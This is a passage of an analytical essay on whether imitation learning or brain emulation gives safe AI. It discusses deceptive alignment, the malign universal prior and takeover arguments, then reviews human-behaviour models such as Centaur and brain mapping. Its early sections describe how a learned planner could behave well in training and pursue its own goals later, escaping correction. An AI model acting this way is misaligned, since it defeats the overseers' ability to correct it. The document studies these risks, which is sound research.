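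In their *AI Magazine* paper, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, which they call the Attention Director, Cartesian Demon, Simplicity of Optimality, Character Destiny, Rational Subroutine and Deceptive Alignment arguments. The Character Destiny argument, which they find in a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, concerns an imitator that takes its own output for the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI.

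Cohen and Hutter call Krueger's argument Simplicity of Optimality. In their version, "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator that saw people do X well might learn to do it as well as possible. That might include first taking over the world to make sure X succeeds. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain all its data. A model that predicted humanlike behaviour in most situations but optimal behaviour in three special ones would be odd. And no human has ever behaved optimally in this extreme sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to tell apart from someone who seizes the world's resources to improve it.

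This is a good answer to the argument as they state it. Bob goes home at six and sends letters with typing errors, so a single day's record is enough to rule out a planner that spares no effort. But Krueger's own worry was about a planner almost identical to Bob's, with one limit missing. Cohen and Hutter consider whether a messy learner might settle on an explanation close to the right one. They answer that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, and that an advanced learner would make the small correction needed. That works if the data contain cases where the correction changes the prediction.

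### What a record can rule out

Suppose one hypothesis is Bob with his limits and the other is the same planner without them. If describing the limits takes 10 bits and the prior halves for each extra bit, the unlimited planner starts out 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as the true Bob.

Most letters don't help tell the two apart, but occasionally Bob is tempted. Suppose the finance office has accidentally given him signing authority over the whole institute's budget and asks whether he would like to give it up. Bob says yes with probability 0.95. The unlimited planner says yes with probability 0.05, because money is useful to it for almost anything. Each time Bob gives up such an advantage, the odds shift by a factor of 19 against the planner.

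| What the record contains | Odds of unlimited planner to limited Bob |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10,000 ordinary letters | 1,024 to 1 |
| The same, and one refused temptation | 54 to 1 |
| Two refused temptations | 2.8 to 1 |
| Three | 1 to 6.7 |
| Four | 1 to 127 |

So a few revealing cases can overcome a strong initial preference for the wrong hypothesis. If such a letter arrives once in 10,000, a record of 25,000 letters has about a 92% chance of including at least one. This supports Cohen and Hutter, because any rich record of human life would contain cases that reveal a planner that takes every advantage.

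Now suppose the unlimited planner has good judgement. It expects that an auditor would notice the signing authority within a week and that Bob's career would suffer if he kept it. So it gives up the authority with probability 0.95, as Bob does. It would act differently only if it could keep what it took, for instance if it were running as a thousand fast copies with access to the institute's computers. However many times Bob refuses, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1, because each refusal is equally probable under both hypotheses. No record of Bob includes a letter that would distinguish the hypotheses, since nobody has ever offered him that chance.

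Cohen and Hutter are right that a killer would be a bad imitation, but training tests an imitation only on the situations in the data. The data are evidence against a planner only if it would have acted differently from Bob in those situations. Their conclusion therefore also requires that a planner matching Bob on all the training data has very little prior weight, or that training is unlikely to reach it.

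There are reasons to accept that premise. A planner with alien aims would have to reproduce Bob's jokes and typing errors to match him, so it would need a model of Bob as well as its own goals and planning. If that extra material took 100 bits, the planner would start with a negligible 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the true Bob's weight. Krueger's planner doesn't need the extra material because it is Bob with something removed. But a longer horizon would often affect ordinary decisions, such as whether Bob agrees to start a twenty-year study, so the record probably contains a good deal of evidence about it. The arguments from Christiano and from Hubinger and colleagues can both be read as attempts to show that an alien planner needs fewer extra bits than it seems to, or that training could find one anyway.

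### Hostile beings in a universal prior

An idealised predictor would consider every possible program, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of its length. This weighting is called the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that programs containing hostile planners might make up a large share of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter named this the Cartesian Demon argument, after Descartes's worry that a demon might be feeding him his experiences.

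*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument using a program that predicts what a person types. The program could simulate the person and the room they are in. It could also simulate the whole universe from the beginning and find the person in it, which takes vastly more computing but perhaps less code, because the early universe may be simpler to describe than a room. Or it could simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

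An indirect method like this can be the shortest one. Xu imagines a programming language in which the programmer must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to type one command, with each letter repeated ten times, that runs ordinary code placed inside quotation marks. The quoted code bypasses any safety features the outer language has.

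The inhabitants of the simpler universe would have a motive to send out what Bob types, correctly and for years, because this would keep their program among the predictor's leading hypotheses. At an important moment they could then send a wrong word that led people here to build something the inhabitants wanted. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a universe that gives rise to such beings, along with a rule for reading its output. He bases this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. By comparison, he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to pick out an important decision made with this prior.

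Xu argues that a program that predicts Bob correctly and then turns on us need not be longer than one that simply predicts Bob. The program in the earlier example, which changed its behaviour with the first letter dated 2031, was longer because it needed an extra clause to specify the change. In Xu's case, the program only has to describe the universe in which the inhabitants evolve, and the inhabitants themselves decide to turn on us.

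Cohen and Hutter reply that an even shorter program exists. To output Bob's typing, the inhabitants have to pick our world from the worlds that might be important and open to exploitation, and then pick the right spot in it. A program could choose at random from the same worlds without simulating any inhabitants. It would need the same information to find Bob, but it would be shorter because it wouldn't have to describe beings who undertake such a demanding and uncertain project. They add that if the argument were sound, we should believe that demons had produced our own experiences. Cohen had also objected in 2021 that the inhabitants couldn't see which part of their universe the predictor was reading, so they wouldn't know what to change. And if they did send a wrong prediction, the people running the predictor would no longer have a reason to simulate them.

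Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes becoming less sure of a similar objection. The universal prior does not assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts. Under this prior, the data could as easily come from the inside of a star, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from somewhere with intelligent life. A program that describes another universe can leave out many of these bits, because that universe's inhabitants care only about places where someone makes decisions. Cohen and Hutter's shorter program can leave them out too if it can describe "important and exploitable" directly. The disagreement therefore depends on whether code can state that idea more briefly than it can describe a universe in which beings evolve who understand it, and nobody has worked this out.

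Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument but listed many conditions that must hold for it to work. The other universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. The beings must have a lot of computing power, care about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. He guessed that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. The blogger nostalgebraist also objected, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, that the beings must understand the predictor well enough to control it without having the computing power to run it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common because methods of solving the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

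Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano thinks only that his argument might apply to the systems people will build. A real machine would also need a limit on running time, which would exclude most programs that simulate whole universes. One commenter on Wyeth's post therefore preferred a predictor that limits both the length and the running time of the programs it considers. The commenter observed that this predictor's total loss can exceed that of any program it considers by at most that program's length in bits.

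Another commenter answered that this guarantee doesn't exclude a learned planner that chooses when to be wrong. If Bob's program were 1,000 bits long, the predictor could lose up to 1,000 bits more than that program over its whole life. It loses about 10 bits each time it gives a probability of only 0.001 to something Bob would certainly have done, so the guarantee allows about a hundred such errors. A predictor whose average error rate looks excellent may still write one disastrous letter. This objection doesn't depend on other universes and applies to any planner that matches Bob until an important case arises.

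### Plans that nobody carries out

Yudkowsky has argued that if a system can simulate a human doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal, it must contain those abilities. Cohen and Hutter use the name "Rational Subroutine argument" for the inference that such a system could be dangerous. If part of the imitator can find the best means to an end, that part may discover that the best means is to take control of humanity, and then take control.

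They make two replies. The first is that an imitator simulating Bob's planning needs to plan as Bob does, fairly well and a little lazily, and it is hard to see how ruthless planning would help it predict him. The second is that finding a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what each action does, and it returns a plan. Suppose it works out how a simulated Bob could manufacture computers by sending emails and moving money. That plan sits in the computer's memory and has no effect on the world unless something carries it out, which predicting Bob does not require.

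The reply seems right about a planning routine escaping by itself. But developers often connect a model's output to email and other tools, and then some of the plans take effect. If the simulation of Bob is accurate in that situation, those should be plans Bob would have made, for his own purposes. So the reply still depends on the simulation being accurate in unfamiliar situations.

In the Attention Director argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, the planner has a goal of its own. A good predictor has to choose what to think about, and whatever makes those choices is in effect pursuing accurate prediction, so it might seek more computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part of the system needs some model of what its choices do, and that the simplest adequate model covers only the computation itself. Its choices have never visibly affected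 the outside world before the computation finished, and its only goal is an accurate prediction, so modeling the outside world as something it can change would add detail for no gain. This reply is reasonably convincing for a system that predicts one word and stops, but weaker for a planner with goals about what happens after the prediction, which is the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

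### A planner that waits for training to end

In a 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues described how a learned planner might survive training by behaving well until training ends, which they call deceptive alignment. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, but Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator. Cohen and Hutter imagine a network containing a planner that believes it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will alter its parameters if it fails to answer as Bob would, and that its answers will later affect the world. The planner therefore answers as Bob would during training and pursues its own goal afterwards.

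Cohen and Hutter doubt that the planner would form those beliefs. Training rewards it for helping to predict one action at a time. It can do that without assuming that the world continues after its parameters next change, or having any view about which part of the world is itself. Language models are trained on plenty of text about how developers train AI systems, but a planner would still have to apply that information to its own case, and it isn't clear why training to predict Bob's letters would reward this.

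Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove such a planner. Some part of the network must work out what Bob would do, because otherwise the answers wouldn't match his. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve that part's output, which takes no computation. Training should therefore gradually repurpose the parameters used for scheming for something more useful, such as catching exceptions. The planner can't prevent this, because it can only approve or not, while training adjusts a huge number of parameters at once. They compare it to a network that has learned to recognise both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gradually loses its ability with music.

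How quickly this happens depends on the details. Suppose the planner's approval is a number g between 0 and 1, produced by the S-shaped function that many networks use for yes-or-no choices. The training signal that passes back through it is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. A planner that approves with near certainty would receive very little correction by this path, though the usual preference for simpler networks would still disfavor it. Cohen and Hutter say their argument isn't conclusive. It is harder to make if the same parameters serve both the planner and the model of Bob, although they think the pressure to specialise would remain.

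### A network too small for Bob's brain

All this assumes that there is an honest model of Bob to find. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a forum comment that today's networks are too small to contain a brain, so realizability fails. As networks grow, she expects them to reach a stage she calls pseudorealizability, in which they could represent a brain, but the brain's description is so long that it has a tiny prior weight.

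Suppose an exact description of Bob's brain takes a billion bits, which is probably far too few, and a rough model of him takes ten million. The exact description is 990 million bits longer. Even if it predicted every word better by a full bit, which is generous, it would need 990 million words to make up the difference. At 2,000 words a working day, Bob writes about 2.5 million words in five years. His letters alone could never justify the exact description, though training on many people would help, because a model could learn what their brains have in common from all of them together.

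The learner therefore needs an easier way to predict Bob. It might work out what people are like from the rest of the world, such as from the fact that brains evolved under pressure to save energy. Kosoy argues that a program able to do this would be a more sophisticated reasoner than the training procedure that found it, and that reasoning at that level can't be fully separated from having goals. In that case, an agent that predicts Bob for its own purposes would have an advantage over a faithful but very long description of him. She expected this shift to happen before AI could draw such conclusions about brains from their wider context. She couldn't name a concrete milestone for the shift, but she thought the language models of the time hadn't reached it.

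Another commenter thought we might better predict when training would find such reasoners by assuming that it favours fast programs rather than short ones. Kosoy doubted that penalising slow programs would exclude agents, since an agent would add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain. The weakest step in her argument is probably the link between good reasoning and having goals, which rests on her own theoretical work. A rough model of Bob could instead be a large collection of habits and shortcuts. Such a model might fail badly on the message to copy 7, but it would have no aims to pursue if an opportunity arose.

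A network large enough to learn both Bob's planning and his limits may still learn one before the other. Suppose modelling his planning improves predictions by an average of half a bit per letter. His limits matter in only one letter in a thousand, and modelling them gains 5 bits on that letter, or an average of 0.005 bits per letter. Planning helps a hundred times as much, so training will probably find it first. For a while, the network would contain something like Krueger's planner. Cohen and Hutter would expect training to add the limits later, and normally it should. But training would have nothing to correct if the planner already understood training and answered those rare letters as Bob would. Cohen and Hutter's comparison with a rock also fits this planner less well, because the same machinery produces Bob's plans and helps predict every letter.

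Wyeth defends imitation in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* while accepting much of this. He thinks any AI that reliably served a person would need a detailed model of their values, and that an imitator gets its values by running such a model. But he requires the model to be a real simulation of the person, one that still acts as they would in new circumstances and over long periods. Its ability to plan must come from the person it copies, not from a separate planner. He considers this a hard problem of engineering and theory, but believes careful builders could learn from their mistakes as they went. They could learn from mistakes that show up in tests, but to detect a separate planner that matches Bob in every test, they would need evidence about what the network computes. Training on recordings of Bob's brain as well as his letters might favour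 a network that computes its answers as he does.

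## How models of human behaviour perform in unfamiliar situations

Experiments can partly show whether an imitator extrapolates as a person would. Psychologists have no complete record of any one person's behaviour, but they have trained language models on what people did in some experiments and measured how well those models predict what people do in others.

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Psych-101 records each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment people choose repeatedly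 between two slot machines, and in another they predict the weather from tarot cards. The researchers trained the model to predict only the people's choices, so Centaur was made by behavioural cloning, with 60,000 demonstrators instead of one.

### From spaceships to magic carpets

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on experiments outside Psych-101. They scored each model by its average log loss per choice, in nats, where lower is better.

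| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the person's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. The rows can't be compared because some experiments offer more answers than others.

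The tests in the second and third rows were not very far from the training data. In the training version of one task, people take spaceships to planets in search of treasure. The new version changes only the story, so that they ride magic carpets instead. The test with a new number of options used three slot machines, and Psych-101 already has experiments with two options and with more than three. The psychologists' model did little better on this test than guessing evenly, which would score 1.10, but its parameters came from a single experiment with two options.

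Logical reasoning is the furthest of the four from the training data, because Binz and colleagues deliberately excluded such problems. Centaur still did better than Llama on it, and on five of six further experiments from outside Psych-101, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. On the sixth, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. None of these experiments were in the additional training data, but Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text about people.

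### Centaur without its instructions

Each transcript includes the person's earlier choices, and people are repetitive, so a model could score well by learning a participant's habits without understanding the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when the text described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once Xie and Zhu removed the earlier choices. Consistent with this, Centaur only matched the psychologists' models in two experiments in the original paper where Binz and colleagues had it predict each choice separately.

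*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur on altered text from the four tasks on which it had done best. One version deleted the instructions, another deleted everything except the choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A model that followed this order would predict J and fit the human data badly. Centaur instead kept predicting what the participants had actually done, and still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. It also beat them on all four with the instructions deleted, and on two with only the choices. Centaur's predictions were nearly always significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding had removed.

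The test with the false order is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. After thirty recorded choices in which somebody ignored an order to press J, a sensible predictor of transcripts should expect them to ignore it again. But the same expectation could be quite wrong for an imitator at work. If engineers give their imitation of Bob a new instruction that Bob would obey, they want it to obey rather than continue his old habits.

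Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated the test much more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and took text away from eight of them in 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = (ln k − loss with text removed) / (ln k − loss with full text),

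where k is the number of possible answers and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly. With the instructions removed, R was 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices left, it was −0.26. For a task with two answers and an original loss of 0.44, those three values would mean losses of about 0.48, 0.72 and 0.76. Tossing a coin scores 0.69.

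So past choices are not enough to predict behaviour in most experiments, and the good results of Xie and Zhu and of Liu and Ding came from a few tasks that are unusually easy to predict from habit. A model scores below chance only if it is confidently wrong, and the text full of vague phrases was unlike anything the models had trained on. Some of the drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar wording and not from the missing information.

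Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, which is the more worrying result for a safety plan. The task in these experiments is often clear from a few trials, so training does little to make a model depend on the instructions. But the message to copy 7 was an instruction, and nothing else in the imitator's record would have shown that its situation had changed.

Binz and colleagues had not answered questions about the instruction tests when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* was published. Their next large study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a reply. They collected a dataset called Psych-201, with 208,021 participants, and used it to test Centaur on tasks that Psych-101 did not contain. The additional training again improved Centaur's predictions, by an average of 0.28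 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10. This is evidence that Centaur did not simply memorise the training experiments, but it doesn't show how Centaur would respond to an instruction that changed what people do.

### Similar scores at home, different scores away

Oh and Gobet also tested their models on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were new to the models. On the familiar experiments, eight models of different sizes had nearly identical losses, between 0.509 and 0.537. On the new ones, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better. The two rules for approving Bob's plans followed the same pattern. Scores on the familiar experiments would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing among the eight models.

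On familiar experiments, all fourteen models trained on ten million human choices beat the best model without that training, but only three did so on new experiments. The other eleven were smaller or from a weaker model family, and the training did not make up for this.

More records of the same kind would probably not help much. As Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants, the gains for their largest model shrank from 0.016 to 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. They kept all 160 experiments in every version of the data, so they didn't measure the effect of a wider range of experiments, but they suspect that it would help more than adding participants. If so, for Bob, a sixth year of letters from the same office would help less than a few weeks of letters from somewhere quite different. They also note that nobody had tested whether such models extrapolate to conditions with more extreme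 outcomes than any in Psych-101.

Binz and colleagues (2026) also found that, across three families of open models, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made it worse at predicting people. The effect was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason), but it has grown. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. The assistants' single best guess also became less accurate, which wouldn't have happened if training had only made them less random than people. This is some empirical evidence for the earlier worry that an argument about imitators doesn't automatically apply to a model that began as one.

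### When the model's own choices come back to it

In most of these tests, the model receives the person's actual earlier choices before predicting the next one, so its mistakes can't compound as they could if it continued from its own choices.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why a model can predict well and still act badly. Suppose somebody plays one slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and switches to another for 45 plays. The rule "repeat the last choice" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that used this rule to choose would never switch, even after its machine stopped paying.

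Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind, in which the better machine became the worse one after 50 turns. Centaur adapted only weakly. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama predicted individual choices less accurately than Centaur but switched more convincingly. The study used a simple simulated learner, not real people, as its standard of comparison, so the result shows less about human likeness than it might seem.

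Their second game, the horizon task, did use human data, and the result directly conflicted with the Centaur paper. People explore more in this game when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in the game and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its behaviour did not show the effect of having more choices left, which the game is designed to measure. Both findings can be true, since two players can earn the same total in different ways. For judging an imitator, it matters more whether the model changes its behaviour when people would.

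The third game, a card-sorting test, was outside Centaur's training data. Players have to discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by colour, and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more mistakes than people did, both by sticking to the old rule after it changed and by abandoning the right one. A model designed for the test was better than Centaur at both predicting and simulating people's choices.

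A later paper, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), reports a more favourable result for Centaur. AI agents designed experiments, ran them on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The theories were then tested on ten human experiments, and the paper reports that theories made this way can generalise to people. The simulated participants chose between pairs of options, in the same text format as Centaur's training data, so the tasks were close to what Centaur had been trained on.

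### One person and the average person

Centaur was trained on data from many people, but the safety argument usually concerns a particular person whom everyone trusts. A model can predict a group accurately and still be wrong about its members. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 7, Ann rates a proposal 2 and Bob rates it 6. A model that predicts 6 for Ann and 2 for Bob gets the average and spread of their ratings right, but is badly wrong about both of them.

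*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests predictions about groups. It measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. A specialised model had an error of 4.5% on unseen questions from survey families in its training data, lower than the 5.1% from a statistical model based on demographics and the 5.6% from using the national figure. On new questions further from the training data, its error was 4.7%, while two stronger general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, had errors of 3.7% and 3.3% after being given a few examples. The Opus models' training data may have included material about similar surveys, which would make the questions less new to them.

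All these errors are small, and the modest gap between 4.5% and 5.6% shows that a group's answers can be predicted fairly well from very little information. But a national figure would be little help to an engineer who wanted to predict what Bob would say.

Giving a model a few facts about a person doesn't seem to be enough either. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This changed the accuracy of individual predictions by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The transcripts already contained the person's earlier choices in the same session, and a person's age may add little to a record of forty plays on a slot machine.

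### Two hours of interview

A longer interview does help with a person's opinions. Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had each model answer the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire, as that person would. The result that people usually quote is 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that 85% of the answers matched. It is

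(share of a person's answers that the model matches) / (share of their own answers that the person repeats two weeks later).

If Bob repeats 80% of his answers and the model matches 68% of them, the model scores 0.68/0.80, or 85%. Models given only demographic facts scored about 70%, so the interview added about 15 points.

Dividing a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because no model should have to predict answers that Bob gives almost at random. But the resulting score can exceed 100%. Suppose Bob answers yes to a question on 80% of days, with no pattern. His answers on two separate days agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always says yes matches him 80% of the time, so it scores 80/68, or 118%, even though it never gives the answer Bob gives on one day in five. If that answer is the one that matters, such as refusing an order, the score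 doesn't reflect the model's main fault.

Results vary widely between questions. On government spending on space exploration, the models matched only 33% of answers, the same as guessing among the survey's three options would give, yet the normalised score was 45%. Raw accuracy was similar on two other questions, at 78% for whether men are better suited to politics than women and 75% for whether the person had moved since the age of 16. However, the correlation between predicted and real answers was 0.28 for the first and 0.72 for the second. When most people give the same answer, as they probably did to the politics question, a model can be right about nearly everyone without being able to identify who answers differently. People may well mention where they have lived during a two-hour interview, and then the model only has to look it up.

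These tests were moderately unfamiliar to the models. The questions were new, but they were put to the same people, in much the same circumstances, soon after the interview. *Identity from the Outside* calls the results the best evidence so far that a model can match a chosen individual, and adds that they cover recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. They don't cover long interaction or judgement by people who know the person well.

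### Digital twins in nineteen new studies

Toubia, Peng and colleagues then tested models of individuals across many experiments at once. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), more than 2,000 people answered over 500 questions. A language model given one person's answers serves as that person's "digital twin". The researchers first tested how well the twins predicted answers they had not been given, compared with random answers and with how consistently people repeated their own answers. They also checked whether the twins reproduced the average effects of experiments.

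*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 further preregistered studies of the twins and the people they represented. Because the studies were new, they tested the twins on material less similar to their data than a held-back question from the same questionnaire would be. The paper describes distortions in how the twins represented those people.

The paper's main measure of individual accuracy is

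1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

This figure can overstate how well a twin predicts a person's answers. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly on a scale from 1 to 7. A twin that predicts 4 for everyone is wrong by 1.71 points on average, and the range is 6, so it scores about 71% even though it uses no information about individuals. A twin's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a model that ignores the individual. The researchers also compare the overall distribution of the twins' answers with the people's, but they consider this arguably less informative, for the reason shown in the example of Ann and Bob.

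*Twin-2K-500* mentions another difficulty, which Gui and Toubia described in 2023. When researchers run an experiment on people, they can change one thing and leave everything else alone. A language model fills in whatever the text leaves out, and what it fills in may depend on what the researchers changed. If they raise the price of a coat in the description, the model's answer might also reflect a better coat or a richer shopper, so the experiment would measure the effect of several changes at once. The message to copy 7 had the same fault, because it didn't specify what the reader could see.

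### New to the model, familiar to people

These researchers tested models only in situations that people had already faced. The magic carpet scenario was new to Centaur, but human participants had completed it, so Binz and colleagues could compare the model's predictions with what those participants did. The nineteen studies used to test the twins were also new to the models, and had included human participants from the start. These tests therefore measure how well a model predicts people's behaviour in situations that are new to the model but not to them.

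None of these studies tests an imitation that works alongside copies of itself, runs for months at a thousand times human speed, or learns that it is software. Centaur did simulate 25 participants at a time, but each run received text written for an ordinary volunteer and had no effect on the others. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur always does the same task, continuing a story about someone else in an experiment, and is never really a participant itself. On that view, a message telling Centaur that it is a copy would just be the start of another story to continue.

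A researcher could tell Centaur that it is one of 25 copies and that the others have already chosen, and have the results the same day. The test might usefully show that Centaur behaves erratically. But if it behaved calmly and sensibly, there would be no human data for checking whether a person would do the same.

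## How brain emulation works and how far it has got

An emulation of Bob could show how he would behave as one of 25 copies, but nobody has emulated a person, or even a mouse. In March 2026 a company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, but neuroscientists disputed the claim. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of a few very small nervous systems, recordings of activity in many neurons, and models that combine the two. These give some idea of which parts of a brain engineers could copy and which they would have to guess.

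In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a detailed early plan for the technology. They call a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outward behaviour, and an emulation if it also reproduces the inner causes of that behaviour at some chosen level of detail. A simulation of Bob can use any functions that produce the right actions, while an emulation has to use F, the function that takes his brain from one state to the next, though it may label the states differently. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep this distinction, and would class a language model trained on somebody's diary as a simulation because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

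Even a good emulation would soon stop matching Bob action for action. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original are doing different things. But brains are noisy, and people stay recognisably themselves in spite of it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain, so that the software Bob would do things Bob might have done.

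The plan also assumes scale separation, which means that somewhere between atoms and the whole brain is a level of detail below which the fine workings no longer matter individually. Computers have such a level, since you can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents in the chip, but turbulent water doesn't, because the small eddies keep altering the large ones. It isn't certain that brains have one, and experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions by stimulating a single neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

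### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Present scanning methods require a dead brain, so the engineers would first record how Bob's neurons respond to stimuli while he was alive. After his death, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software would line up the pictures and trace each neuron from one slice to the next, and people would correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. After the scan, the engineers would have to infer whatever they had failed to record, whereas engineers building an imitator can go back to Bob with another question.

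Zanichelli and colleagues describe how far both kinds of measurement had got by 2025.

| Animal | Wiring mapped down to single connections | Single neurons recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain | Tens of thousands of neurons |
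| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

Wiring diagrams of brains are getting cheaper. Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain, with roughly 100 million neurons, would cost $10 billion, and mapping a human brain, with 100 billion, would cost $10 trillion. The real figures would probably be higher at today's prices, because mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated and take longer to check. Images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would also take up about a million terabytes of storage, although the best compression methods might reduce that to about 8,000. The fly's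 brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years to map. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* estimates that the mouse's will take another 10 to 15 years.

Recording will be harder to scale up than mapping, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that engineers will be able to map large brains long before they can record from most of the cells in them. Microscopes can image a preserved brain for as long as necessary, but recording requires a living brain that has to survive the experiment, and instruments can reach only so many cells at once. The usual method for recording large numbers of neurons makes them glow when they are active, but it typically takes 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to detect single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Electrodes detect spikes but reach a few thousand neurons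 at most. Recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal's head is usually clamped in place.

### What the wiring leaves out

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. In the McGovern Institute's article, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital models of small nervous systems, says that scientists still haven't managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

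One reason is that electron microscopes show very little chemistry. An engineer can see that one neuron connects to another, but often can't tell which chemical the first releases or which receptors the second has, and so can't tell whether a signal will excite the second neuron or quiet it, or how strongly. Brains also use hundreds of slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

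Recordings of activity fill some of the gaps, but they can leave the same ambiguity as Bob's letters. Suppose neuron C receives connections from neurons A and B, and fires whenever

w_A·a + w_B·b ≥ 2,

where a is 1 if A is firing and 0 if it isn't, and b does the same for B. The connectome shows both connections but not the strengths w_A and w_B. If A and B always fired together while the engineers were recording, and C fired each time, the recordings show only that the two strengths add up to at least 2. Strengths of 3 and −1 fit the data, and so do strengths of 1 and 1. When something new makes A fire alone, C fires in the first case and stays silent in the second. This is the problem of the controls and the signatures again, inside Bob's head.

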